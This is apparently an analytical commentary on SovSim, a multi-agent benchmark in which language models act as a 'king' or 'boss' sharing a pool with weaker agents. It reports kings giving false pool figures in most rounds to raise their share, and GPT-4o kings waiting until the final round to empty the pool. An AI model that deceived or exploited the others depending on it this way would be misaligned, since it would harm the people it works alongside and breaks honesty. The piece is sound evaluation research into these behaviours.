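The limit on what the boss can take seems to matter a great deal. Among the six main models, pools lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With GPT-5, pools lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and fewer than four with a king. SovSim tests only a $30 limit and no limit, but a suite could vary the limit as an asymmetry setting to find where behavior changes.

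Misreporting had less effect on survival than the averages suggest. In a regression on the six main models, it shortened the pool's life by a further 0.7 rounds, which was not statistically significant. But it increased the king's share of what the others had left from about 56% to 65%. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. A false figure isn't always a means of exploitation. In one run, an o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing.

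Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made almost no difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, the two models retested, so the role names don't explain the results.

### Foresight and regard in SovSim

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* concludes that cooperative alignment in language models is fragile and doesn't carry over to unequal power. The survival rates are weak support for this, because keeping the pool alive is usually in the king's own interest. Suppose the other agents take $12 each, leaving $84. The king gets $28 once if it takes everything, but if it takes $24, it gets $23 and can do the same next round, because the remaining $60 doubles. A selfish king that planned ahead would preserve the pool for 11 rounds and empty it in the twelfth.

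An immediate collapse is therefore better evidence of poor planning than of selfishness. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and ended the game after one round, so the whole group earned about $42, compared with $953 for GPT-4o's groups under the same rules. In their written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's kings compared payoffs within a single month and ignored later months. Lack of knowledge does not explain this, because all six main models chose the better long-term strategy at least 92% of the time in separate tests.

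Some collapses began with the weaker agents. Weaker agents using o3, o4-mini and sometimes GPT-5 reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. Llama-3.3-70B's agents took moderate amounts at first but didn't cut back enough as the pool shrank. Since every agent in a game uses the same model, we can't tell from the survival rates how much of the damage the king caused. Placing a GPT-5 king among GPT-4o agents, and a GPT-4o king among GPT-5 agents, would help to separate the king's effect from that of the other agents.

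GPT-4o's record with a king closely matches that of the selfish king who plans ahead, although it looks like the most considerate behavior in the main results. Its kings took modest amounts until round 11 and then about $75 in round 12, which they justified in their written reasoning by the absence of future rounds. In that last round, each dollar taken gains the king about 8 cents and costs the other three agents 75 cents in total. A king that valued each of their payoffs even one-eighth as much as its own would take nothing. GPT-4o may have understood its task as maximising its own payoff, in which case this would be a failure of social alignment but not of direct alignment.

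*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* finds GPT-4o closest to human kings because it took $17.40 in the first round, against the human average of $18.16. But the human kings played only one round, while GPT-4o had a reason to take less because 11 more rounds were coming. Its twelfth and last round is a fairer comparison, and in that round it took more than people did on either reading of the human figure.

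Even the results for equals show this pattern. Groups using Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned $920, which is what a group gets by taking $60 in each of the first 11 rounds and the whole $120 in the last (11 × 80 + 40). A round counts as survived only if at least $12 remains, so these pools seem to have lasted 11 rounds, but the paper's tables list 12. A suite adapted from SovSim should hide the number of rounds to test the effect of prudence, and announce the last round to test for regard.

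### Conflicting scores and few runs

SovSim's total payoff and efficiency score also conflict. Each dollar taken lowers the group's total payoff by about 67 cents, so the total is highest, at $1,440, when nobody ever takes anything. The efficiency score, however, peaks when agents take $60 per round, which yields a total of only $960. With a boss, GPT-4o had a higher total payoff than GPT-5 ($1,083 against $942) but a lower efficiency score (0.74 against 1.00).

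Total payoff measures welfare better than the efficiency score does, because the payoff formula already includes the benefit of taking money. The efficiency score comes from an earlier simulation, GovSim, and treats money left in the pool beyond the $60 needed for regrowth as wasted. In SovSim, that money adds to the payoffs of all four agents. Taking it doesn't reduce the next round's pool, so an agent can gain at the others' expense in every round without endangering the resource. How far an agent stays below the sustainable limit may therefore be a better measure of its regard for others than whether the pool survives.

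Five runs per entry is also a small sample, and in some cases the five runs amount to fewer than five independent results. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely output each time, which leaves little variation between runs. For example, Gemini-3.1-Flash's groups earned $916 in every run with a king. With more random sampling, GPT-4o's survival rate with a king fell from 100% to 80%, a difference of one run. The six main models date from 2024 and 2025, so their planning failures may be weak evidence about newer systems.

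### From prompted models to trained agents

Other benchmarks for language models cover parts of the same problem. GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, could provide a baseline for how models treat equals, but its games are symmetric, so they can't show what a model does with an advantage. The models in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* allocate tasks and have considerable power over the recipients, but the score doesn't count anything the allocator gains for itself. The score therefore measures how a model balances equality against return on investment more than whether it resists the temptation to favour itself.

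None of this is direct evidence about agents trained by reward in Coins or Harvest. SovSim gives its language models a description of the payoffs, but the payoffs never change the models' policies. A model that empties the pool in one run starts the next with the same policy, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can learn from the lost reward. Earlier training also gives language models habits and expectations, including ideas about how kings behave, that agents trained from scratch don't have.

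The SovSim game would still be a useful addition to a suite, because its rules are simple enough for researchers to calculate what a selfish player should do. They could train selfish agents on it for thousands of games, with partners that each take $12 every round. Agents in the king's seat should learn to preserve the pool until the last round and then empty it. If they did, the early collapses in SovSim would look like a weakness of particular language models rather than an effect of power. If they didn't, researchers would have found a problem with the training before relying on the same methods in Harvest, where the best selfish strategy is unknown.
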